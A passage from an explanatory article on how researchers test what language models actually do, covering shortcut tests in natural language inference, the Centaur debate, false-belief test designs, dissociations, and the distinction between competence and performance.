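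Larger language models may vary less. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 full pretraining runs of small language models and found them highly consistent apart from a few outliers. But McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT were also highly consistent until they were tested on items where the shortcut failed. Companies usually release a single trained copy of a large model, so outsiders cannot check whether a second copy would pass the same shortcut test.

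### Answering without the question

HANS tests for a rule about how two sentences match, but a model might also ignore one of the sentences altogether. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, argued that an interesting inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. An easy check is therefore to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone and measure how often it is right.

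Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested a simple program that saw only the words and pairs of words in the hypothesis, without the premise. It got 67% right on SNLI, an older collection, and about 53% on MNLI. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35%. The cues came from the people who wrote the hypotheses. Given the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", one writer produced a contradiction by adding "not": "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Many others also used negation, so "nobody", "no" and "never" became signs of a contradiction, as did "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity.

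Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test items into those the program had answered correctly and those it had not. The best model they tested that read both sentences scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The items without obvious cues may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap does not measure that reliance exactly.

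Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, made a stronger objection. A person taught the task from hypotheses alone would have to rely on the cues, but might learn to do it properly if given both sentences. A classifier that succeeds without the premise therefore shows only that a model could ignore the premise, not that any model does.

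They tested this with conflict items, which they made by taking items that a simple classifier could solve and rewriting the premise so that the right answer changed but the hypothesis and its cues did not. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise had the girl walking an ox in a lush green field. In the new premise the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the answer changes from "contradiction" to "entailment". RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, answered between 76% and 90% of the rewritten SNLI items correctly for five of the six possible changes of answer. For the sixth, from "neutral" to "entailment", it scored 42%, not much better than guessing among three answers. RoBERTa was therefore using the premise most of the time, though the cues may still have determined its answers in the sixth group. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness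 to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that models trained on the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) applied the method to eight current language models in November 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.7. They deleted all the nouns from both sentences and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. With three possible answers, guessing scores 33.3%, so a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps 36.7 of its 56.7 points above chance, or 65%. Seven of the models answered without reasoning first. They kept between 36% and 70% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool language models and so left fewer cues. Grok 4.7, which always reasons before it answers, kept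 similar shares on both (43% and 38%).

MNLI has been online for years, so the models might have recognized the damaged items from their training data. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new items from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, including its cues, while others avoided the best-known cues. When the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When they instead deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removed "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept less of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%). The shortcut explanation predicts both results, while memorization cannot explain either because the items were new.

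The same models correctly answered 93% to 98% of the intact items that had no known cues. They evidently used the cues when little else was left of an item, but did not need them when they had the whole item. This supports Srikanth and Rudinger's distinction between what a model can do with a partial question and what it does with a complete one.

Two language models wrote the items without known cues. They were instructed to avoid those cues, but the items may still contain others that nobody has identified. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that inference items written by GPT-4 contained stronger cues to their answers than items written by people. Classifiers trained on human-written hypotheses alone scored 82% to 88% on GPT-4's items, compared with 64% to 72% on SNLI.

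A model can succeed on an incomplete question without using a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also gave six models yes-or-no questions about biomedicine without the passages that contained the evidence. The models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing, most likely because they already knew the answers. Removing input can show that the remaining information was enough for a good score. Whether using that information counts as cheating depends on what the test is supposed to measure, which researchers dispute in the case of Centaur.

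### Centaur and the missing instructions

In July 2025, *Nature* published a paper on Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychological experiments. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. Each training text describes one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and what happened next. Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the choice the person made.

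Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. The preprint, *Centaur* (2024), reports that in one social game the model also predicted human responses better than artificial ones (64% versus 35%). Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that the preprint presented Centaur as the first unified model of human cognition, a claim that the developers toned down in *Nature*. Pirolli regards Centaur as a model of behavior without cognition.

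Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suspected that Centaur was mostly continuing patterns in the participants' earlier choices. They found that it could outperform the cognitive models even without a description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models when the earlier choices were missing.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had matched people best. In one of them, participants learn which kinds of tree grow well in each of two gardens. Each line of the record gives the tree's leafiness and branchiness, the garden, the key the participant pressed, the points earned, and the points the other key would have earned. Liu and Ding changed the input in three ways.

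| Condition | What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive models |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | The record of the session | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instruction | The same record, after an order always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Choices only | The sequence of keys the person pressed | 2 of 4 |

On every task, Centaur did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the intact input. Liu and Ding accept that the model is sensitive to context, but conclude that it does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

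Some conditions support this conclusion better than others. Without the instruction, the record of the garden task still mentions the trees, the gardens and the points, so an attentive reader could work out most of the task from it. The misleading instruction was meant to prevent that, but Centaur had to predict a participant who had never seen it. If the record shows someone repeatedly pressing I, a good predictor should conclude that this person is not following an order to press J. We would expect a model to ignore the order if it could not understand it, but also if it understood the order and inferred from the record that the participant was doing something else.

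Only the last condition removes the task completely. In it, Centaur saw only a list of key presses, yet on two tasks it predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models had in the original study, where they had the details of each trial. This may partly reflect weaknesses in the cognitive models. If past choices predict the next one so well, a model of the task that makes little use of them fails to capture part of how people behave.

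The best defense of Centaur is that patterns in a person's past choices are legitimate information for predicting the next one. Someone who has pressed J ten times in a row in a game of chance has probably found that J gives good rewards, and people also have habits of repeating or alternating that a theory of behavior ought to explain. Xie and Zhu do not deny this. They object that relying too heavily on these patterns leaves out how people respond to the task itself, and that a prediction that would be the same for any task cannot show how people solve a particular one.

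*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested how much such models depend on the task. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data and removed parts of the input for eight of them across 27 experiments. They scored predictions on a scale where 1 is as good as with the full text and 0 is no better than chance. Removing the instructions lowered the average score to 0.84. Replacing the details of what participants saw and earned with vague words such as "a shape" and "some points" lowered it to −0.12, and leaving only the choices lowered it to −0.26. Most of the models' predictive success therefore depended on what participants had seen and earned. The instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found.

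These results conflict less than they seem to. Choice history was also enough for Oh and Gobet's models on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across the 27 tasks. Liu and Ding had picked the four tasks on which Centaur did best, so their findings may not be typical either. However, scores below zero suggest that vague wording did more than remove information, because a model that only lacked the details could have given every option the same probability and scored 0. These models must have made confident wrong predictions, perhaps because they had never seen text like this in training. Some of the loss may therefore come from the unfamiliar input.

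Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials, which avoids that problem because every trial remains intact. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects. The order of earlier trials carried no information, and shuffling them barely changed the predictions. Shuffling changed the predictions in another experiment, where people chose between sums of money paid at different times and each offer depended on the previous answer. A model that only continued patterns in a sequence should have been sensitive to trial order in both experiments.

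All fourteen models beat the best model without such training on the experiments they had trained on, but only three did on eighteen new ones. Similarly, *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) reports that when methods use language models to predict behavior from written descriptions of a task, their predictions could reverse the true relationship between the variables under new experimental conditions.

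For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's study but received no response before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who had no part in either study, told Live Science that four tasks did not refute the broader program but were enough to shift the burden of proof.

Even if Centaur uses all the information that participants had, it may not necessarily process that information as they do. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, point out that Centaur was trained to agree with human choices, so we should expect agreement whatever its mechanism. They gave other language models information about the structure of one well-known learning task instead of training them on people's choices. These models matched human behavior about as well as Centaur did, and some of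 the differences were not statistically significant. When systems that learned a task in such different ways fit the data equally well, the fit is weak evidence for any one of their mechanisms.

### Asking for the rule

A researcher who has no particular shortcut in mind can ask the model how it solved the problem. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a simpler version of ARC's colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle is about one basic concept, such as "inside and outside" or "horizontal and vertical". The models, including OpenAI's o3, received each grid as rows of numbers representing colors.

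Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that when the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other rules either failed to fit the examples or fit them without using the intended concept. In a puzzle that nearly everyone saw as being about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3's rule did not mention orientation or fit the examples, but it happened to give the right grid. Gemini's rule used the numerical values of the color codes, which mean nothing in the puzzle. It fit all the examples but gave the wrong grid.

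The stated rules are evidence about the mechanism only if the models used them. As evidence that they did, Mitchell says that a model's rule almost always described the grid it had produced, even when both were wrong. Matching errors are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the model may have followed the rule to produce the grid, or it may have found the grid some other way and then written a rule to fit. The match is equally likely in both cases, so it cannot show which one happened.

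A stated rule is better used to identify a suspected shortcut, which researchers can then test. If Gemini's stated rule uses the numerical values of the colors, a researcher can give it the same puzzle with different numbers for the same colors. The intended solution stays the same, but a rule about the numbers leads to a different grid or stops working. If the model's answer changes as its stated rule predicts, the statement was probably accurate. Researchers can run the same test on people, whose 90% also rests on their own reports. A stated rule needs this checking even when it is the intended one, because a model trained on many descriptions of grid puzzles could state the usual rule without having used it.

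### Predicting errors from the training objective

*Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 study by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, predicted that language models would make more errors when the right answer was an unusual sequence of words. The reasoning was that a model trained to predict the next token should produce probable text more easily than improbable text, even when probability is irrelevant to the task.

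In a simple cipher, each letter stands for another letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding one is a good test because shifting the letters one by one works equally well whether the result is an ordinary sentence or an odd one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, and 13% when it was improbable. Mitchell cites this work as an example of how much researchers can learn from a model's errors.

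GPT-4 could not have got 13% of the improbable messages right by guessing, so it must have been decoding to some extent. It may have worked out some of the letters and filled in the rest with likely words, much as people read smudged handwriting. The result is evidence against GPT-4 using a procedure that only shifts letters, but many other procedures would produce the same pattern. HANS tests for one particular rule, whereas this approach predicts which items will be hard across many tasks but does not show how the model solves any of them.

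McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* The model did much better than earlier ones, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. It was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it used fewer reasoning tokens on those items. Researchers can therefore use token counts to detect the influence of probability even in models that get every answer right.

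## Dissociations: when one ability fails and another does not

Psychologists also look for mechanisms by testing whether one ability can fail while another keeps working. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes thinking, call this pattern a dissociation. A patient who can no longer read but still understands speech shows a single dissociation. If another patient can read but no longer understands speech, the two together show a double dissociation. Researchers can also change the test. When a change helps in one condition and hurts in another, the result is a crossover interaction.

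### From damage to mechanism

Damage that impairs reading but spares the understanding of speech produces a single dissociation. This is only weak evidence that the two abilities don't rely on exactly the same machinery, because one task may be harder. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, summarizes an argument the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice made in 1988. If one system handles two tasks and one needs more of the system's capacity, partial damage can make the more demanding task impossible without affecting the other task.

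Suppose that addition takes 30 units of some mental resource and long division takes 60. A patient left with 50 units can add but not divide, although both tasks draw on the same resource. No patient could divide but not add, because anyone with 60 units also has 30. If researchers find such a patient, the difference in difficulty cannot explain both cases. Shallice therefore held that this pattern, called a double dissociation, can show that two tasks rely on different parts of the mind.

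Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged this inference with an artificial neural network. The network pronounced written words by way of their meanings and had no separate component for any kind of word. Yet some damage mainly impaired abstract words, and other damage mainly impaired concrete ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more semantic features, the units of meaning the network used to represent a word. They therefore benefited more from the recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and depended less on the feed-forward connections from spelling to meaning. As a result, damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, while damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more.

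The double dissociation reflected a real difference in how much abstract and concrete words depended on the same connections. But it would have been wrong to infer that each kind of word had its own module.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations were the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a thousand copies of a network at random, most will lose about as much of one ability as of the other, but a few will lose far more of one. If nobody saw the rest, those few would look like evidence for two modules. Plaut raised a similar concern about studies of single patients. The same concern applies to anyone who tests dozens of language models and reports the two with the most contrasting scores.

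Dunn and Kirsner (2003), in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, returned to a problem they had analyzed in 1988. According to Kadlec and van Rooij, the earlier analysis showed that a stronger pattern, called a reversed association, is enough to infer at least two processes. An ordinary double dissociation doesn't support that inference, because a change in a single quantity can move two scores in opposite directions. For example, a doctor who only becomes less cautious about diagnosing a disease will be right about more of the sick patients and wrong about more of the healthy ones. In a reversed association, the scores move in opposite directions in one comparison and in the same direction in another. If the doctor later becomes more accurate with both sick and healthy patients, something besides caution must have changed, such as skill.

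Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits. The doctor's caution is the most useful comparison for false-belief tests, because a model that tends to name an object's old location will do well when the character is wrong about where the object is and badly when the character is right.

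### Sixteen versions of each story

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, built a test that can reveal such a tendency. They wrote 12 new scenarios. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Four things vary independently:

- Sean watches Anna move the book, or he is out of the room.
- The last sentence is "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".
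- The passage mentions the box first, or the basket.
- The passage mentions the box last, or the basket.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each scenario, or 192 passages. Every passage mentions each place twice, so counting mentions does not help. Sean leaves the room in both the true-belief and false-belief versions of his story, so noticing that he left does not help either. In the true-belief version, he leaves after watching the move.

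The table shows the answers that three procedures would give. Belief tracking uses what Sean saw. The first-place rule gives whichever place comes first in the passage. The rule that "thinks" implies "not so" gives the book's actual location unless the last sentence contains "thinks", in which case it gives the other place. The table omits the place mentioned last, which none of the three procedures uses.

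| Sean saw the move | Last sentence | Mentioned first | Belief tracking | First-place rule | "Thinks" implies "not so" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | thinks | box | box | box | box |
| No | thinks | basket | box | basket | box |
| No | goes to get | box | box | box | basket |
| No | goes to get | basket | box | basket | basket |
| Yes | thinks | box | basket | box | box |
| Yes | thinks | basket | basket | basket | box |
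| Yes | goes to get | box | basket | box | basket |
| Yes | goes to get | basket | basket | basket | basket |

The top row is the ordinary false-belief test, on which all three procedures give the same answer. Mentioning the basket first distinguishes the first-place rule from belief tracking. The rule about "thinks" still matches belief tracking on every false-belief story that uses that word, so detecting it requires a different verb. Even then, a model could get all 96 false-belief passages right by always naming the place where the object started, and only the stories in which Sean watches can reveal this.

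The design also gives the overall score a baseline of 50%. Every false-belief passage has a true-belief counterpart with the same verb and the same order of mention but the opposite answer. A procedure that ignores whether Sean saw the move gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right, however it combines verbs and word order. A score reliably above 50% therefore requires using the part of the story about what Sean saw, but not necessarily tracking his beliefs. The true-belief version says that Sean "watches" Anna, so a rule that looks for that word would succeed on this story.

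Trott and colleagues gave the passages to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two places. It assigned the correct place the higher probability in 74.5% of passages. It was more likely to name the starting place when the passage mentioned that place first, and when the last sentence contained "thinks". Its answers thus showed signs of all three procedures in the table, and no single procedure would produce them.

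Human accuracy depends on which participants are counted. Each of 1,156 people read one passage. The researchers excluded those who failed a check on where the object had been, along with a few others, and the remaining 613 were right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy among everyone who named one of the two places, whether or not they passed the check, was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The researchers consider 82.7% a better estimate for attentive readers, since most wrong answers to the check questions named neither place.

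### Forty-one open models

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the test with 41 open-weight models. For 14 of them (34%), whether the character saw the move had a statistically significant effect on the answers. Accuracy averaged 56.4%, and the best model reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 and again below the 82.7% for people.

Larger models did better, gaining about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Seven more models, most with at least 70 billion parameters, all responded to what the character had seen, but the best reached only 73.4%. The sentence-completion format lowered scores only slightly. When the researchers asked the 21 models trained to follow instructions a direct question instead, their average rose from 59.4% to 62%.

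These models date mostly from 2023 and 2024 and answered without reasoning first. The sample also excluded closed commercial models, so the scores are weak evidence of what the newest systems can do.

People in the 2026 study, too, were more likely to name the old location after "Sean thinks" than after "Sean goes to get". A plausible reason is that a speaker who agrees with Sean would normally say that he *knows* where the book is, so "thinks" suggests that he may be wrong. The size of this effect in people was in the middle of the range for the models. The effect of what the character had seen was larger in people than in any of the 41 models.

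Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle explain how people respond to "thinks", but not how sensitive they are to what others know. This argument relies on a dissociation that could be due to a difference in difficulty. Linking one word to mistaken beliefs is probably easier to learn than working out who saw what, and the models may have been too small or too simply trained for the harder task. The 70-billion-parameter models did no better than the best 13-billion-parameter model, which is some evidence that size is not the whole explanation.

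### When "thinks" helps and when it hurts

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the 192 passages to 17 open models from six families. Three of these families have public training data, so the researchers could check whether the test had leaked into it. They searched the later-stage training examples of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 for the wording of the passages and found no matches. A web archive used in earlier training contained some of the test's project pages but not the passages.

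This is good evidence that those models had not memorized the test word for word, though Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that the passages closely follow the Sally-Anne format.

Across the 17 models, ending a passage with "thinks" raised accuracy when the character's belief was false and lowered it when the belief was true, which is a crossover interaction. The table shows this for four sizes of OLMo 2, given in billions of parameters, at the end of initial training.

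| Belief and last sentence | 1 | 7 | 13 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, "goes to get" | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| False, "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| True, "goes to get" | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
| True, "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |

A researcher who tested the 13-billion-parameter model only on false-belief stories ending in "thinks" would report 93.8% accuracy. But on true-belief stories with the same ending, the model scored 18.8%, far worse than guessing.

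Each story offers only two locations, so the table also shows how often each model named the old one. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model named it in 93.8% of false-belief stories and 81.2% of true-belief stories, a difference of about 13 points. With "goes to get", the figures were 54.2% and 10.4%, a difference of about 44 points. The wording that produced the higher false-belief score therefore made the model less responsive to what the character had seen.

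A single tendency to name the old location raises one score and lowers the other, so the crossover does not show two separate abilities. But that tendency alone cannot explain why, with "thinks", both scores were higher in the 32-billion model than in the 13-billion model. This looks like a reversed association, which would mean that at least two things affect the answers, such as the wording and some use of what the character saw. The evidence is only suggestive, because each score is based on 48 passages and the rise from 93.8% to 97.9% is a difference of two passages.

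Further training to follow instructions weakened the crossover, whereas further training to reason strengthened it. The researchers measured the probabilities of the two places directly after the last sentence, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning first.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues caution that their results do not necessarily mean that the models lack genuine reasoning about beliefs, because wording and familiar story patterns may interact with such reasoning and sometimes interfere with it. They would still attribute theory of mind to a model only if it did equally well whether the character's belief was true or false. People might not meet that standard either, since they show the same bias after "thinks" and found the true-belief stories somewhat harder.

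### Adding and removing "thinks" inside a model

To test whether the wording itself caused the shift, Kouwenhoven and colleagues intervened in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers took pairs of passages that differed only in the last sentence and calculated how these numbers changed when "goes to get" became "thinks". They called the difference a think vector. They then added this vector to the model's internal numbers, or subtracted it, while the model processed a scenario they had not used to calculate the vector.

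Adding the vector to passages with "goes to get" raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Subtracting it did the opposite. In passages that already said "thinks", subtracting the vector also worked as expected, but adding more of it did not help and lowered accuracy on false beliefs, which was already near the maximum. These results are better evidence of a cause than the scores alone, because the researchers changed the model's internal state without changing the story.

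But the vector captures every difference between the two endings, not just the meaning of "thinks". "Sean goes to get the book from the basket" suggests that the book really is in the basket, which may push the model toward the true location as much as "thinks" pushes it away. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend testing more verbs, such as "believe" and "assume". A more neutral ending, such as "Sean will look for the book in the", would help show which phrase causes the effect.

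### Language and thought

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, apply the idea of a dissociation to everything a language model does by separating formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as the agreement rule that requires "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. They warn that fluent text is poor evidence of good thinking, and that bad reasoning is equally poor evidence of a bad grasp of language.

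The distinction comes from research on people. Brain areas that respond when people read or listen do not respond when they do arithmetic, reason logically or think about what others believe. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and navigate complex social situations. These findings come from two very different methods, and both support a separation between language and thought in the brain.

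Mahowald and colleagues describe models up to GPT-4 as having nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. This is a single behavioral dissociation, and a difference in difficulty could explain it, because making a verb agree with its subject probably takes less computation than solving a logic problem. A model that reasoned well in broken English would be much harder to explain by difficulty.

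Evidence from the order in which models learn abilities has the same weakness. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored above 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens of training, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief stories. This gap could reflect two mechanisms, or a single learning process in which easier abilities develop first.

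The gap in scores is also partly out of date. A model that solves open mathematics problems is not a good example of strong grammar combined with poor formal reasoning. A narrower gap would not show that one mechanism handles both grammar and reasoning, since two separate mechanisms can both work well. Determining whether the mechanisms are separate requires evidence from inside the networks.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, report a contrast between different kinds of thinking. They tested six open models from 2024 on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, and most scores matched or exceeded typical human ones. The models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, compared with about seven for people. But they did much worse than people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the player has to infer a sorting rule from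 feedback and notice when it changes.

The results do differ between the tests, but the first test may not measure memory in a model. A person has to remember the digits after they are gone, while a model can copy them from its prompt. The models did worse when copying was not enough. Their accuracy at repeating 15 digits in reverse order ranged from 0% to 83%.

### What others know and what the player knows

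*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models with a text game. The model plays on a team with B, against C and D. It reads a description of who put which object in which container and who left the room, and then learns which player must name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can pass without losing points, or give up half a point to ask or tell another player what the container holds.

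If B has to answer but left before someone switched the objects, the model should tell B what is there now. If the model has to answer but its own character left while others stayed inside, its information may be out of date, so it should ask B.

When they had to act without written reasoning, the most recent models did about as well as people at judging whether B needed to be told, but none did much better than chance at judging whether to ask for information themselves. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each chose correctly 98.3% of the time in the task about B's knowledge and 50.0% in the task about their own, the same score they would have gotten by always passing. With written reasoning, some models reached the human level on both tasks.

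Ackerman tried to rule out the game's difficulty as an explanation. When given a list of what each player knew or believed, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 acted correctly every time in the task about their own knowledge, so they could follow the rules and payoffs. For models that answered without reasoning, extra changes in what a player knew or believed lowered scores on tasks about other players, as one would expect if the models were tracking those changes, while extra irrelevant events did not consistently lower scores. Ten human players did well on all the tasks.

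But the two tasks differ in what the text describes. When B has outdated information, the text describes the switch that B missed, but when the model has outdated information, the text describes no switch because the model's character was not there to see one. The model has to infer that something might have happened. It may therefore have difficulty with unreported changes, whoever missed them, rather than with its own knowledge in particular. The list of what everyone knew also removed this difficulty, because it included a reminder that things can happen while a player is outside. In a better comparison, B and the model's character would both leave while others stay, and researchers would then ask the model whether B can be sure what the container holds.

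Ackerman also asked six models directly whether they, or B, knew for certain what was in the container. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.1 showed a double dissociation. GPT-5.2 was right about B 100% of the time and about itself 52.5% of the time, while DeepSeek V3.1 was right 81.7% and 74.2% of the time. The two models cannot simply have different amounts of one ability, because each beat the other on one question. A difference in how often they answer "no" could explain the result. A model that says "no" more often will catch more gaps in its own knowledge, but will also deny that B knows things that B does know.

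### Damaged networks and damaged brains

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used a dissociation in a model to learn about people. According to an influential theory, naming a picture involves choosing a word by its meaning and then assembling its sounds. Trouble choosing the word might lead someone to call a cat a "dog", while trouble assembling the sounds might lead them to say "mat".

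The researchers used LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes both images and text. It chooses among words but has no stage for assembling sounds. They knew this from its design and did not have to infer it from its answers, as they would with a patient. They predicted that a damaged LLaVA would make errors of meaning on the same pictures as people with aphasia, but that its errors of sound would not match theirs.

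Yang and colleagues damaged the model by adding random noise to its connections, then collected about 37 million of its attempts to name pictures. They compared the results on 175 pictures with those of 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke. For six of eight kinds of response, including correct answers, the model and the patients tended to give that response to the same pictures, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.50. The two exceptions were real words that sound like the right one, such as "mat", and invented words unlike the right one. Their correlations were 0.11 and 0.08, and neither was statistically significant.

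The study partly avoids the problem of single cases that Plaut described, because it averages over 50 rounds of random damage. It also tested a prediction that could have failed. Still, the boundary between the two groups of errors is less sharp than "six of eight" suggests. The 95% confidence interval for sound-alike words (−0.04 to 0.26) overlaps the interval for errors of meaning (0.17 to 0.46). When one layer was damaged, the correlation for sound-alike words rose to 0.27.

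Invented words that do resemble the right one are also a problem for a simple two-stage account. The theory treats them as errors of sound, yet the model's errors of this kind correlated with the patients' at about 0.35. Yang and colleagues, who had made no firm prediction about these errors, propose that they depend on how hard it is to find a word for the picture, a difficulty that patients and the model share. The same explanation could apply to some of the other matches. Stethoscopes and microscopes were hard for both to name, and this alone could make several kinds of error correlate even if different mechanisms produced them.

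Yang and colleagues suggest testing their account more directly by giving a model like LLaVA a component trained on the sounds of speech. If the account is right, the model's sound-alike errors should then begin to occur on the same pictures as the patients' errors.

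## Competence and performance: what a success or a failure proves

Passing or failing a test does not prove whether someone has the ability it measures. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky gave psychologists their usual terms for this gap. Competence is an underlying capacity, such as a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. English speakers who slip and say "I swimmed yesterday" still know the past tense of "swim". They understand "The dog who bit the cat barked" at once but struggle to understand "The dog that the cats that the boy feeds chase barks". Both sentences follow rules they know, but the longer one overloads their memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, contrasts such errors with English speakers' failure to understand Mandarin, a language they have never learned.

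*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without assuming that a model knows anything. Performance is how well a system's behavior meets some standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

Training can let a model succeed without competence, much as cheating does for a student. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on questions about the order of a group of people. It learned to answer perfectly when the questions used wording it had practiced. When the same kind of question used "in front of" and "behind", which it had not practiced, its accuracy stayed at about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who tested only the practiced wording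 would have thought the model understood ordering.

Conversely, a student may know the material but panic in the exam. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers use Chomsky's distinction almost exclusively to discount models' successes and seldom to excuse their failures.

### Removing the obstacle

Psychologists who study babies and animals deal with this problem by using tests that do not depend on the suspected limitation. Firestone gives the example of babies who drop their toys as if they did not expect them to fall, but who may just have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed babies some objects resting on a surface and others floating without support. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

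Changing the test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. In the 1970s researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar for combining them.

Firestone applied the same approach to image classifiers, the neural networks that label photographs. People may miss pixel changes like those that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon only because the human eye blurs details that a digital file contains. Researchers put a model of the retina in front of several classifiers and found changes that still made them mistake a cat for a dog. Those changes also made the cat look more like a dog to people who saw the image briefly. Some of the apparent difference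 in how people and classifiers recognize objects therefore came from differences in the visual information they received.

Other failures were harder to explain away. Nine classifiers could learn to judge whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Poor visual acuity could not explain this, and neither could the response options, since people and networks chose between the same two labels. Even ducklings can do similar tasks. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network did no better than chance after a million. Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep. These classifiers date from about 2018, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that researchers can apply the distinction between competence and performance without excusing the failure.

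### Four abilities, each tested in two ways

Webb and colleagues attributed GPT-4's failures on letter-string puzzles to the auxiliary demand of counting. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish such demands from ordinary difficulty. For example, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas word problems add an auxiliary demand because the model must also work out which sum the story describes.

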